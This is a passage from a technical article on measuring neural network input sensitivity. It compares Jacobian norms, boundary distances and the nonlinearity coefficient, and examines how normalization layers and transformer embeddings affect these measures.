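If $R$ is computed with the spectral norm, an input step of 1% of $\|x\|$ changes the logits by at most $R$% of their length, to first order. If it is computed with the Frobenius norm, a random step of that length changes them by about $R/\sqrt{d}$%. In the two-by-three example, the input has length 1.5, and the length of the logits and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian are both $\sqrt{34}$, so $R = 1.5$.

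A caveat by Forouzesh and colleagues about their own measure, $S$, shows why both divisors are useful. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying the data by $\alpha > 1$ and dividing the network's output by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the logits and the loss unchanged, but it lowers $S$ if the noise keeps its size. They say $S$ falls by a factor of $\alpha^4$, but it should be $\alpha^2$, because the Jacobian is $\alpha$ times smaller and $S$ is proportional to its square. Their formula for the loss also implies $\alpha^2$, since it contains $S$ multiplied by the mean square of the input. They reasonably add that the problem doesn't arise when all the networks receive the same data. $R$ avoids the problem even when the data differ in scale, because the larger $\|x\|$ cancels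 the smaller Jacobian.

Both lengths in $R$ depend on where zero is, which is the measure's weakness. Adding 10 to both logits in the example changes no probability but lowers $R$ from 1.5 to 0.44. Subtracting a mean from the inputs has a similar effect. CIFAR-10 pixels have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so their root mean square is 0.53. Standardization therefore multiplies the Jacobian norm by 0.25 but the typical input length by only $1/0.53$, and $R$ falls by a factor of 2.1. An all-black image has $R = 0$ in pixel units, however large the Jacobian norm is there.

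### Distance to the decision boundary

Dividing a margin by the length of its gradient gives the first-order distance to the decision boundary. With several classes, the nearest boundary counts:

$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|} ,$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. Output scale cancels, as it did for the base and scaled models in the previous section, and so does any shift common to all logits. In the two-by-three example the distance is $2/\sqrt{18} = 0.471$. A step of exactly that length against the margin's gradient brings both logits to 4.012, because the squared terms happen to cancel along that line.

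Using only the runner-up class takes one backward pass, but the runner-up doesn't always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 3, and the gradient differences for the second and third classes have lengths 1 and 4. The boundary with the second class is then at a distance of 1, and the boundary with the third is at 0.5. Checking the five or ten highest logits is a reasonable compromise for a network with 1,000 classes.

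Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how far such estimates are from the perturbations an attack needs. They divided the margin by their computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, by an estimate of the global constant, and by an estimate of the local constant near each image, and compared the resulting distances with the smallest perturbation that the DeepFool attack found. For an ordinarily trained network, replacing the upper bound with the global estimate multiplied the distance by 39.9. Replacing the global estimate with the local one multiplied it by another 1.13, and DeepFool's perturbation was 1.82 times as long as this last distance.

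Nearly all the looseness comes from the upper bound. The distance based on a local gradient is within about a factor of two of the distance found by the attack, but only the distance based on the upper bound is a guarantee. The two estimated constants are just the largest gradients found in a search, and a better attack might find a shorter perturbation.

The ratio is unreliable where the margin is nearly flat, because a gradient close to zero gives an enormous distance even if the function becomes steep nearby. A few such images can dominate an average, so the median over images is safer. Another option is to divide by a typical margin for the whole dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, do this for noise that a provider adds to a model's logits to deter copying. They note that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 may have margins ten times those of the small network MobileNetV2, so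 the same noise does very different damage. When they divided the noise variance by the squared median margin, accuracy fell along nearly the same curve across architectures on a given task. The corresponding measure for input noise is $\|J\|_F$ divided by the median margin. It is stable, but it no longer shows whether the images with large Jacobians are the ones with small margins.

### The nonlinearity coefficient

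Philipp and Carbonell's nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) replaces the lengths of $x$ and $f(x)$ with their spreads over a dataset:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\, J(x)^\top\right)}{\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)}} .$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_f$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the logits. The numerator is the mean squared output change from extending the linear approximation across the typical spread of the data. The denominator is the actual spread of the outputs. For a linear function $Ax + b$, both equal $\mathrm{tr}(A\,\mathrm{Cov}_x A^\top)$, so the NLC is 1. If the NLC is 10, the linear approximation at a typical point would leave the range of actual outputs about a tenth of the way across the data.

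The nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) and a Jacobian norm can rank functions in opposite orders. For a standard normal input $x$, the function $10\sin(0.1x)$ is almost a straight line over the data and has a root-mean-square slope of 0.995. The function $0.1\sin(10x)$ oscillates rapidly, but its root-mean-square slope is only 0.71. The NLC of $\sin(kx)$ at any amplitude is $k\sqrt{\coth(k^2)}$, which is 1.00 for the first function and 10 for the second.

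The covariance matrices remove both shifts and scales, so standardizing the inputs leaves the NLC unchanged. Using the output spread also reveals a problem that relative sensitivity probably would not. In deep ReLU networks with a common initialization, Philipp and Carbonell found that gradients stayed about the same size as depth increased, while the NLC and the test error both rose. The outputs for different inputs had become nearly identical, which shrinks their spread but not their length.

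*The Nonlinearity Coefficient: A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design* (Philipp, 2021) proves that for Gaussian inputs the NLC is at least 1, with equality only for linear functions. Real data can give lower values. For example, if $f(x) = \tanh(3x)$ and the data consist only of the points −1 and 1, the slope at both points is 0.030 and the outputs are ±0.995. The NLC is therefore 0.030, although the function is far from linear between the points. A trained classifier can also have an NLC below 1 if it is flat around its data and steep between classes.

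The NLC also gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. In Philipp and Carbonell's prepared version of CIFAR-10, 810 of the 3,072 dimensions held 99% of the variance. The other 2,262 count fully in a Frobenius norm but contribute very little to the NLC unless the network is extremely steep along them. This weighting keeps duplicated inputs from affecting the NLC, but it also makes the NLC a poor guide to adversarial perturbations or pixel noise, which can change the input along any of those directions. The NLC is also a single number per model and dataset, so it can't identify which images the model is sensitive to.

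### Differences between data points as probes

Computing the numerator doesn't require the covariance matrix, which has over 22 billion entries for an ImageNet-sized input. If $x'$ is a random data point and $\bar x$ the mean, $x' - \bar x$ already has covariance $\mathrm{Cov}_x$, so it can serve as an input-side probe. Philipp and Carbonell proceed as follows:

1. Run the dataset through the network once to find the mean input $\bar x$ and the mean output $\bar f$.
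2. Run it through again and average $\|f(x) - \bar f\|^2$, which gives the denominator. Doing this in one pass, by subtracting $\|\bar f\|^2$ from the average of $\|f(x)\|^2$, loses precision when the outputs have a large common offset.
3. Draw a random data point $x$ and a Gaussian output vector $u$, and compute the VJP $u^\top J(x)$.
4. Draw a second data point $x'$ and record the square of $u^\top J(x)(x' - \bar x)$.
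5. Average over many draws, divide by the denominator and take the square root.

The NLC estimate used 100 batches of 250, or 25,000 draws. If the Jacobian has one dominant direction, the data are roughly normal along it, and all images are equally sensitive, each recorded value has a relative variance of 8. The average then has an error of $\sqrt{8/25{,}000} = 1.8\%$, and the NLC has an error of 0.9%.

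The same number of passes can give a more precise estimate if one takes the inner product of each VJP with thousands of data points instead of one. This removes nearly all the noise from $x'$ and cuts the relative variance from 8 to 2, and the inner products take almost no computation compared with a backward pass. The squared length of a JVP with $x' - \bar x$ is equally precise because it doesn't use $u$. The difference of two random data points divided by $\sqrt2$ can replace $x' - \bar x$, since it has the same covariance and doesn't require the mean.

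### The NLC and test error

Philipp and Carbonell generated 750 fully connected architectures at random, 250 for each of three datasets, and computed each one's NLC before training. They trained each architecture with 40 learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation error. In the loss function, they divided the logits by the logits' initial root-mean-square size to stop output scale from affecting training.

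The networks with the lowest test errors all started with an NLC between about 1 and 3, and the best achievable error rose with distance from that range. Some networks inside the range also did badly, many of them with outputs whose common offset was large compared with their spread. Several networks with a very high NLC reached zero or almost zero training error, so the problem was poor generalization rather than an inability to fit the training data.

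This is strong evidence that the initial NLC can identify hopeless architectures. It is much weaker evidence that the NLC can rank trained models, because the NLC after training correlated significantly less with test error than the NLC before training. The random architectures were also unusually varied, and candidates for a practical task probably differ far less. A ReLU layer multiplies the NLC by about 1.21, and a 49-layer network with batch normalization had an NLC of 7,376.

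Philipp later added 552 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and widened the recommended initial range to between 1 and 5. No single value in that range suited every type of architecture. He also warns that changing the mix of architectures in the sample could change the correlations by almost any amount, so the width of the useful range is more informative than a correlation coefficient.

### How each measure responds to rescaling

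The changes in the table are defined as follows. For input scale, the pixels become $a$ times as large and the first layer compensates. For logit scale, all logits become $s$ times as large. A common shift adds the same function of the input to every logit. For resolution, the image is doubled in size and the network pools it back to the original size. For class count, a ten-class network gains 990 classes whose logits have typical sizes, spreads and gradients but are never close to the largest logit.

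| Measure | Input scale | Logit scale | Common shift | Resolution | Class count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$ | $\div a$ | $\times s$ | changes | $\div 2$ | $\times 10$ |
| Probability norm $\lVert J_p\rVert_F$ | $\div a$ | changes | unchanged | $\div 2$ | about unchanged |
| Calibrated norm $\lVert J\rVert_F/T^*$ | $\div a$ | unchanged | changes | $\div 2$ | $\times 10$ |
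| Relative sensitivity | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged | about unchanged |
| Distance to the boundary | $\times a$ | unchanged | unchanged | $\times 2$ | unchanged |
| Distance divided by data spread | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| NLC | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged | about unchanged |

The data spread in the second-to-last measure is the root-mean-square distance of the images from their mean. Centring the logits first makes every measure marked "changes" in the common-shift column invariant to a common shift. Without centring, a large linear shift moves the NLC towards 1, however nonlinear the differences between the logits are.

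### When raw units are the right choice

A measure that is unchanged by every rescaling can't show how much a disturbance of a given physical size affects a model's output. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and one model classifies low-contrast X-ray images with a pixel standard deviation of 0.05 and a Jacobian norm of 50. Another classifies photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a norm of 10. After standardizing the inputs, both norms are 2.5, but sensor noise of 0.01 per pixel changes the X-ray model's logits by 0.5 and the photograph model's by 0.1. To compare the effects of such noise, it makes sense to keep the inputs in pixel units and normalize only the output, as the distance to the boundary does.

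Attack sizes also depend on the input units. Chiron and colleagues report the share of images with a guaranteed radius of at least 36/255, which is 0.14 for inputs scaled from 0 to 1 but about 0.56 for standardized CIFAR-10 inputs. A program that computes the Lipschitz constant for standardized inputs and compares the resulting radius with 0.14 would overstate the network's robustness by a factor of four.

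The right choice for resolution depends on the source of the noise. If two cameras collect the same light on sensors of the same size, but one has four times as many pixels, each of its pixels receives a quarter of the photons. Random variation in the photon count is then twice as large relative to the signal, which cancels the benefit of the halved Jacobian norm of a network that pools. Rounding to 256 grey levels, however, adds an error of the same size per pixel at either resolution, so the lower norm does reduce the effect of rounding on the output.

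## What normalization layers do to the Jacobian

Normalization layers divide activations by a measure of their spread, so the network's Jacobian depends on that spread. Batch normalization computes it across images, and layer normalization computes it across the units of a layer for one image. Leaving the network in training mode, feeding in an almost constant input or rescaling the weights can each change the measured sensitivity without changing what the trained classifier does.

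### Batch normalization in evaluation mode

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that replaces each activation $a$ in a channel by

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current mini-batch. In evaluation mode they are fixed numbers, usually running averages that the program stored during training. The layer then only scales and shifts each channel, and its derivative is the constant $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$.

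With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the factor $\gamma/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$ is about 3 when the variance $v$ is 0.25 and about 74 when $v$ is 0.0004. A large factor doesn't necessarily make the network sensitive, because a channel often has a low variance when the weights feeding it are small, and the small weights and large factor cancel in the Jacobian.

In evaluation mode, batch-normalization layers use stored averages, which need to match the network. PyTorch starts them at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so in an untrained network these layers do practically nothing in evaluation mode. Before measuring such a network, one has to run some data through it in training mode. A measurement accidentally made in training mode can alter the model, since each forward pass updates the averages.

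### Training mode and the other images

With batch normalization in training mode, the logits of one image depend on every image in the batch, so "the Jacobian at $x$" is defined only for a given choice of the other images. The full Jacobian has blocks $J_{nm} = \partial z_n/\partial x_m$, the derivatives of image $n$'s logits with respect to image $m$'s pixels. The blocks with $n \ne m$ are the cross-example terms, which are zero in evaluation mode.

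The random-projection algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues differentiates one sum over the whole batch, $\sum_n u_n \cdot z_n$, with respect to each image. In training mode the gradient for image $m$ is therefore

$$g_m = \sum_n J_{nm}^\top u_n , \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|g_m\|^2 = \sum_n \|J_{nm}\|_F^2 ,$$

if the probes are independent and have unit variance. The intended value is $\|J_{mm}\|_F^2$ alone. The program gives no warning, because the gradient has the right shape and usually a plausible size.

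A single channel in a fully connected layer shows how large the extra terms are. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the channel over a batch of $N$ images and $\hat a_n$ the normalized value for image $n$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon$ negligible,

$$\frac{\partial \hat a_n}{\partial a_m} = \frac{1}{s}\left(\delta_{nm} - \frac1N - \frac{\hat a_n \hat a_m}{N}\right).$$

The next subsection derives the same formula for layer normalization. The table below gives the sum of squares for roughly normal activations, as a share of its value when $\mu$ and $v$ are held fixed.

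| Batch size | Image's own terms | Cross-example terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| 100 | 96% | 2% | 98% |

With two images, the normalized values are $+1$ and $-1$ whatever the inputs, so small changes in the input have no effect. With 100 images, the average norm over the batch is nearly right, but the norms for individual images can still be wrong. Suppose a later ReLU blocks this channel for one image, whose activation is one standard deviation from the mean, and passes it for the other 99. The blocked image's own response is zero, but the algorithm records a norm of about 14% of the typical one, because changing that image shifts the mean and variance used to normalize the others.

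In a convolutional layer, the statistics also cover all positions in the image, which makes each layer's cross-example terms smaller. These terms can still build up over many layers.

The fix is to switch the network to evaluation mode before the forward pass. To check this, one can differentiate a logit of the first image with respect to the whole batch, and the gradient for every other image should be exactly zero. If a training penalty needs the current batch's statistics, the program can treat $\mu$ and $v$ as constants during differentiation, which also removes the cross terms.

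Philipp deliberately keeps the derivatives of each example's output with respect to the other examples in the batch. He treats the whole batch as one input and all its outputs as one output, because he wants to describe how an architecture behaves during training. This definition is consistent, but the result depends on the batch size and isn't comparable with a norm measured in evaluation mode.

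### The layer-normalization Jacobian

Layer normalization uses the activations of one image only, so it behaves the same way in training and evaluation. Let $a$ be the vector of the layer's $d$ activations, $m$ their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. Leaving out $\varepsilon$ and the learned scale and shift for now, the layer computes

$$\hat y = \frac{a - m\mathbf 1}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac1d\,\|a - m\mathbf 1\|^2 ,$$

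where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The numerator changes with $a$ at the rate $I - \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/d$. Differentiating $s^2$ gives $2s\,\nabla s = 2(a - m\mathbf 1)/d$, so $\nabla s = \hat y/d$. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial a} = \frac1s\left(I - \frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}\right) - \frac{a - m\mathbf 1}{s^2}\,\frac{\hat y^\top}{d} = \frac1s\left(I - \frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat y\hat y^\top}{d}\right).$$

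The vectors $\mathbf 1$ and $\hat y$ are perpendicular and each has length $\sqrt d$, so the matrix in brackets removes those two directions and leaves every direction perpendicular to both unchanged. Subtracting the mean cancels a step along $\mathbf 1$, which adds the same amount to every activation, and dividing by $s$ cancels a step along $\hat y$, which stretches the activations away from their mean. Two singular values of the Jacobian are therefore zero, and the other $d-2$ all equal $1/s$. For three or more activations, the spectral norm is $1/s$ and the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{d-2}/s$.

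Take $a = (1, 1, 5, 5)$. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2 and $\hat y = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$. The Jacobian is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0$. Raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the first output by about 0.025 and lowers the second by the same amount.

For $(2.99, 2.99, 3.01, 3.01)$ the output is the same, but $s$ is 0.01 and the spectral norm is 100. When a vector's entries are almost equal, the layer magnifies the small differences between them, including noise.

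In practice the layer divides by $\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}$. The $d-2$ equal singular values become $1/\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$, which can't exceed $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, this cap is about 316, and the norm in the example drops from 100 to 95. The stretching direction also gets a small singular value, $\varepsilon/(s^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}$, because the division no longer cancels a stretch completely. With $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ the cap is 1,000, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ can make two models' norms differ threefold on nearly constant inputs, though it hardly matters elsewhere.

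Such inputs occur when a model normalizes small patches of pixels. For a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, the normalization layer's Jacobian has a norm of 267. A few such inputs can dominate a dataset average. If the Jacobian norm is 1 for 999 inputs and 316 for one, the median is 1 and the mean is 1.3, but the root mean square is 10. Comparing the root mean square with the median reveals such cases.

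The learned scale $\gamma$ multiplies row $i$ of the Jacobian by $\gamma_i$, so the spectral norm is at most $\max_i |\gamma_i| / s$.

### RMS normalization

RMS normalization skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square $\rho$ of the activations. The same steps give

$$\hat y = \frac a\rho, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial a} = \frac1\rho\left(I - \frac{\hat y\hat y^\top}{d}\right).$$

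The Jacobian of RMS normalization removes only the scaling direction. Its spectral norm is $1/\rho$ and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{d-1}/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the root mean square of the activations. For $(1,1,5,5)$ the spectral norm is 0.28, compared with 0.5 for layer normalization. For $(2.99, 2.99, 3.01, 3.01)$ it is 0.33, compared with 100 for layer normalization. Nearly constant activations therefore don't inflate the Jacobian unless they are also close to zero, where $\varepsilon$ again caps the spectral norm at $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

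### Larger inputs, smaller Jacobians

Layer and RMS normalization give the same output for $a$ and $10a$, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Any function with this property has a Jacobian that shrinks as the input grows. If $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$\alpha\,J(\alpha x) = J(x), \qquad J(\alpha x) = \frac{J(x)}{\alpha} .$$

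If a network starts by normalizing the pixels of each image, doubling an image's contrast halves its Jacobian norm and leaves the prediction unchanged. The change in norm matters for noise of a fixed size, but a larger norm on a low-contrast dataset doesn't mean that the model learned a more complicated function. The product of the Jacobian norm and the input length is the same for the original image and the higher-contrast one.

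Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases or normalization doesn't change its Jacobian. Batch normalization in evaluation mode uses fixed statistics, so it doesn't cancel the contrast of an image.

Without $\varepsilon$, a non-constant function whose output doesn't depend on input scale has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trivial case by considering only inputs of length at least 1.

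### Rescaling the weights

If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix $W$, multiplying $W$ and its biases by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies the activations and their standard deviation by $\alpha$. The layer divides by that standard deviation, so $\alpha$ cancels and the network computes the same function, with the same input Jacobian. Ioffe and Szegedy make this point about batch normalization and add that larger weights receive smaller gradients, which limits their growth.

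A product of weight norms does change. If ten such matrices each grow by 20% during training with no change in direction, the product rises by a factor of $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ for an identical function. Whether the product of layer norms also changes depends on how one counts the normalization layers:

- For batch normalization in evaluation mode, the stored variance grows by $\alpha^2$, so the factor $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ falls by $\alpha$. A product that includes this factor stays the same.
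- For layer normalization, the worst-case factor is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ whatever the weights are, so the product still grows by $\alpha$. It is also enormous. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $\gamma = 1$, 24 such layers alone contribute $316^{24} \approx 10^{60}$.

This rescaling is a useful test of a measurement program, because multiplying one weight matrix by 10 should leave the Jacobian norm unchanged. With batch normalization, the test must also multiply the stored mean by 10 and the stored variance by 100, or the evaluation-mode network will compute a different function.

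A product of weight norms that leaves out the normalization layers may not be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Soleymani and colleagues construct batch-normalized networks in which every weight matrix only rotates its input, so the product of weight norms is exactly 1, but the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth.

### How much of the drop is logit scale

Forouzesh and colleagues found that adding batch normalization to classifiers "dramatically" lowered both the test loss and their noise response $S$, though they show this only in plots and give no numbers. They conclude that batch normalization improves performance by making the network less sensitive to input perturbations.

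A change in logit scale could explain most of normalization's effect on the Jacobian. The CIFAR-10 comparisons used initial weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, which makes them far larger than usual. Without normalization, each hidden layer of 100 ReLU units then multiplies the mean squared activation by about 50. With batch normalization, only the last layer's weights affect the logit scale.

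Suppose an untrained network has three hidden layers of 100 units. The pixels have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise is 0.1 per pixel, as in the paper. Without normalization, the mean squared change in a logit is, to first order, $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 50^3 = 3{,}840{,}000$.

With batch normalization before each ReLU, the noise variance after the first layer is $0.01/0.0625 = 0.16$ times the activation variance. Each further hidden layer multiplies this ratio by 1.47, because a ReLU's outputs have a mean square of 0.5 but a variance of only 0.34. The next normalization layer subtracts their shared mean, which doesn't reduce the noise, and then divides by the smaller spread that remains. After two more hidden layers the ratio is 0.344, and the output layer multiplies it by 50, for a mean squared change of 17.2.

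| Typical size for one logit | Without batch norm | With batch norm |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the noise | 1,960 | 4.1 |
| Spread across images | 3,080 | 5.8 |
| Change divided by spread | 0.64 | 0.71 |

*Calculated for wide layers with random weights.*

Batch normalization makes the raw response about 470 times smaller, and $S$, which is proportional to the squared change, drops from 384,000 to 1.7. But the response is 12% larger relative to the spread of the logits.

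Training could change this by an amount the calculation doesn't predict. But the weights start with a typical size of 1 and the optimizer's step size was 0.001, so much of the initial scale probably remains. The lower test loss isn't enough to decide between the two explanations, because it also depends on logit scale. Reporting accuracy, or dividing $S$ by the squared spread of the logits, would distinguish them.

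The paper also says that $S$ before training is the same with or without regularization layers, because these layers affect only training. In the calculation above, however, batch normalization changes $S$ by a factor of more than 200,000. The claim would hold if $S$ were measured in evaluation mode with the initial stored averages, because the layers are then practically inactive.

### Evidence from predictions under noise

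Accuracy on noisy images doesn't depend on logit scale, and the evidence suggests that batch normalization lowers it. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports that batch normalization reduced robustness to noise and small adversarial perturbations by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. Soleymani and colleagues compared matched small convolutional networks with and without batch normalization on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The normalized networks often stayed accurate at very low noise but then lost accuracy abruptly, while the others declined more gradually. These results concern noise large enough to change predictions, so they don't show which network has the larger derivative at a clean image.

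Theory gives a reason to expect higher relative sensitivity in deep networks. *Batch Normalization* conjectures that the singular values of each layer's Jacobian may be close to 1. In the calculation above, each hidden layer after the first multiplies the relative size of the noise by $\sqrt{1.47} \approx 1.21$, the same factor by which a ReLU layer multiplies the NLC. This factor is fairly close to 1 but compounds to about 14,000 over 50 layers. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also finds that a normalized sensitivity grows exponentially in batch-normalized networks without skip connections. It attributes this growth to the normalization layer, which damps directions in which the signal varies a lot and amplifies those in which it varies little.

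Soleymani and colleagues construct an extreme case of this amplification. They represent a batch as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. They then compare a matrix whose columns are linearly dependent with a nearby one whose columns are barely independent. A suitable rotation mixes the features so that the dominant pattern almost cancels in one column, and normalizing that column to length one magnifies the small remainder. Repeating this layer after layer turns an exponentially small difference into one of fixed size, while the dependent columns stay dependent.

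This result is a worst case. In the paper's experiments, the constructed pairs of inputs separated exponentially with depth, but for random nearby pairs the median and 95th percentile of the same ratio stayed nearly flat. Random probes and the largest norm over a sample of ordinary inputs would therefore both miss the effect. The result also concerns training mode, where the whole batch is the input and the batch statistics change with it. In evaluation mode, the same network with linear activations would be a fixed linear map.

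Soleymani and colleagues nevertheless use the construction to explain how trained classifiers respond to noise. They treat a single image as a matrix of pixels and predict that noise that raises its rank will do more damage than noise that changes only its singular values. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, independent pixel noise was much more harmful than singular-value noise of equal size. But adding one random offset to each row or column was also much more harmful, even though it often left their rank measures unchanged or lowered them. The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch, not the rank of one image's pixel matrix. The experiment shows that the structure of the noise matters, but it is weak evidence that the theorem's mechanism is the cause.

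## Measuring transformers and language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't change by 0.01, so the model has no derivative with respect to its tokens. But the model first looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the later steps are differentiable. Researchers therefore differentiate with respect to the embeddings. The norm of the resulting Jacobian depends on an arbitrary scale in the weights, and it describes changes too small to turn one token's embedding into another's.

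### The arbitrary scale of the embeddings

Most current language models are pre-normalization transformers. Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every attention or feed-forward layer $F_l$ reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(N(h_l)), \qquad z = W\,N(h_L).$$

Here $N$ is the normalization, and the unembedding matrix $W$ produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Now multiply all embeddings by a positive number $\alpha$, along with the last weight matrix and bias of every $F_l$:

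1. The stream starts at $\alpha h_0$.
2. If the stream at layer $l$ is $\alpha h_l$, the layer still reads $N(\alpha h_l) = N(h_l)$. It adds $\alpha$ times its old output, so the stream becomes $\alpha h_{l+1}$.
3. The last stream vector is therefore $\alpha h_L$, and the final normalization removes the $\alpha$.

Every token sequence gets the same logits as before. If $f$ is the old map from embeddings to logits and $g$ the new one, then $g(\alpha x) = f(x)$, and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

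$$J_g(\alpha x) = \frac{J_f(x)}{\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a model that produces the same text looks ten times less sensitive, so a raw embedding norm can't rank two language models.

The argument still holds with two adjustments. Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models divide by $\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}$, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), so the rescaling is exact only if $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. In models that reuse the embedding matrix as $W$, the final normalization's learned scale must also be divided by $\alpha$.

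Even two measurements of the same model can differ in scale. Gemma models multiply each embedding by $\sqrt d$ before the first layer, which is 48 for Gemma-2-2B. Differentiating with respect to the embedding before this multiplication therefore gives a Jacobian norm 48 times as large as differentiating with respect to the embedding after it.

Noise tests on embeddings have the same problem. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) try to detect confident but wrong answers by adding Gaussian noise of 0.1 per component to the question's embeddings and measuring how the loss gradient in the last transformer block changes. They use the same noise for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whatever the size of each model's embeddings. This matters little for their main result, which only ranks answers within one model. They evaluate the ranking by AUROC,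 the probability that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one. They report that noise levels from 0.001 to 1 changed the results by less than 2%, but in their table, AUROC for Llama-2-7B on the SQuAD question set was 0.69 with noise of 0.1 and 0.80 with noise of 1.

### Steps the size of a token

Multiplying the norm by the length of the embedding cancels $\alpha$, but the result still depends on any component that all the embeddings share. The difference between two embeddings avoids this. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, then

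$$J_t\,(e_b - e_a)$$

is the first-order prediction of how the output changes when $b$ replaces $a$ at position $t$. For a single output, such as one logit, one backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and inner products with the embedding table then give the prediction for every possible replacement.

The weakness of this measure is that the step from one token to another is long. Attention shows how badly a derivative can predict its effect. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights from a softmax over scores. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, work through a case where each position holds a single number. Position $i$ gives position $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$. When $x_i = 0$, all $n$ weights are equal, and the derivative of the output at $i$ with respect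 to $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac1n + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) .$$

Moving $x_i$ away from zero spreads the scores apart, and spreads them faster when the other numbers are further apart. Their variance has no upper limit, so the derivative is also unbounded, and dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The table shows the case $a = 1$ with three positions holding $x_1$, 10 and −10.

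| $x_1$ | Output at position 1 | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10.0 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 42 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.009 |

At $x_1 = 0$, the derivative predicts that a step of 1 will raise the output by 67, but the actual increase is 10. At $x_1 = 1$, the softmax is saturated and the derivative predicts almost no change, yet moving from there to $x_1 = -1$ changes the output by 20.

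Kim and colleagues point out that bounded inputs make attention Lipschitz. In a pre-normalization transformer, attention receives only normalized vectors, and $\varepsilon$ limits the derivative of the normalization, so for a fixed sequence length the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh's statement that vision transformers have no theoretical upper bound is therefore true of the attention layer alone but too strong for the usual normalized network. Their decision to give only local estimates is still sensible, because the global bound is very large. At width 4,096, a normalized vector can have length 64, so the variance can reach 4,096, and the normalization can contribute another factor of 316. If the matrix that produces the scores has norm 1, the bound for a single layer is already over a million.

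Kim and colleagues also propose attention based on distances instead of dot products, which has a Lipschitz constant with a finite bound over all inputs. This method requires the same weights for queries and keys, and the bound is still about 23 times as large for 10,000 tokens as for 100. For ordinary models, local norms remain more practical. They give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and measure the response to small disturbances near the tested texts.

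### Substituting tokens

The alternative to a derivative is a substitution test, which replaces one token, runs the model on both versions of the text and averages the change in the logits or probabilities over positions and replacements. The result doesn't depend on the embedding scale, and the test works on any model that returns probabilities.

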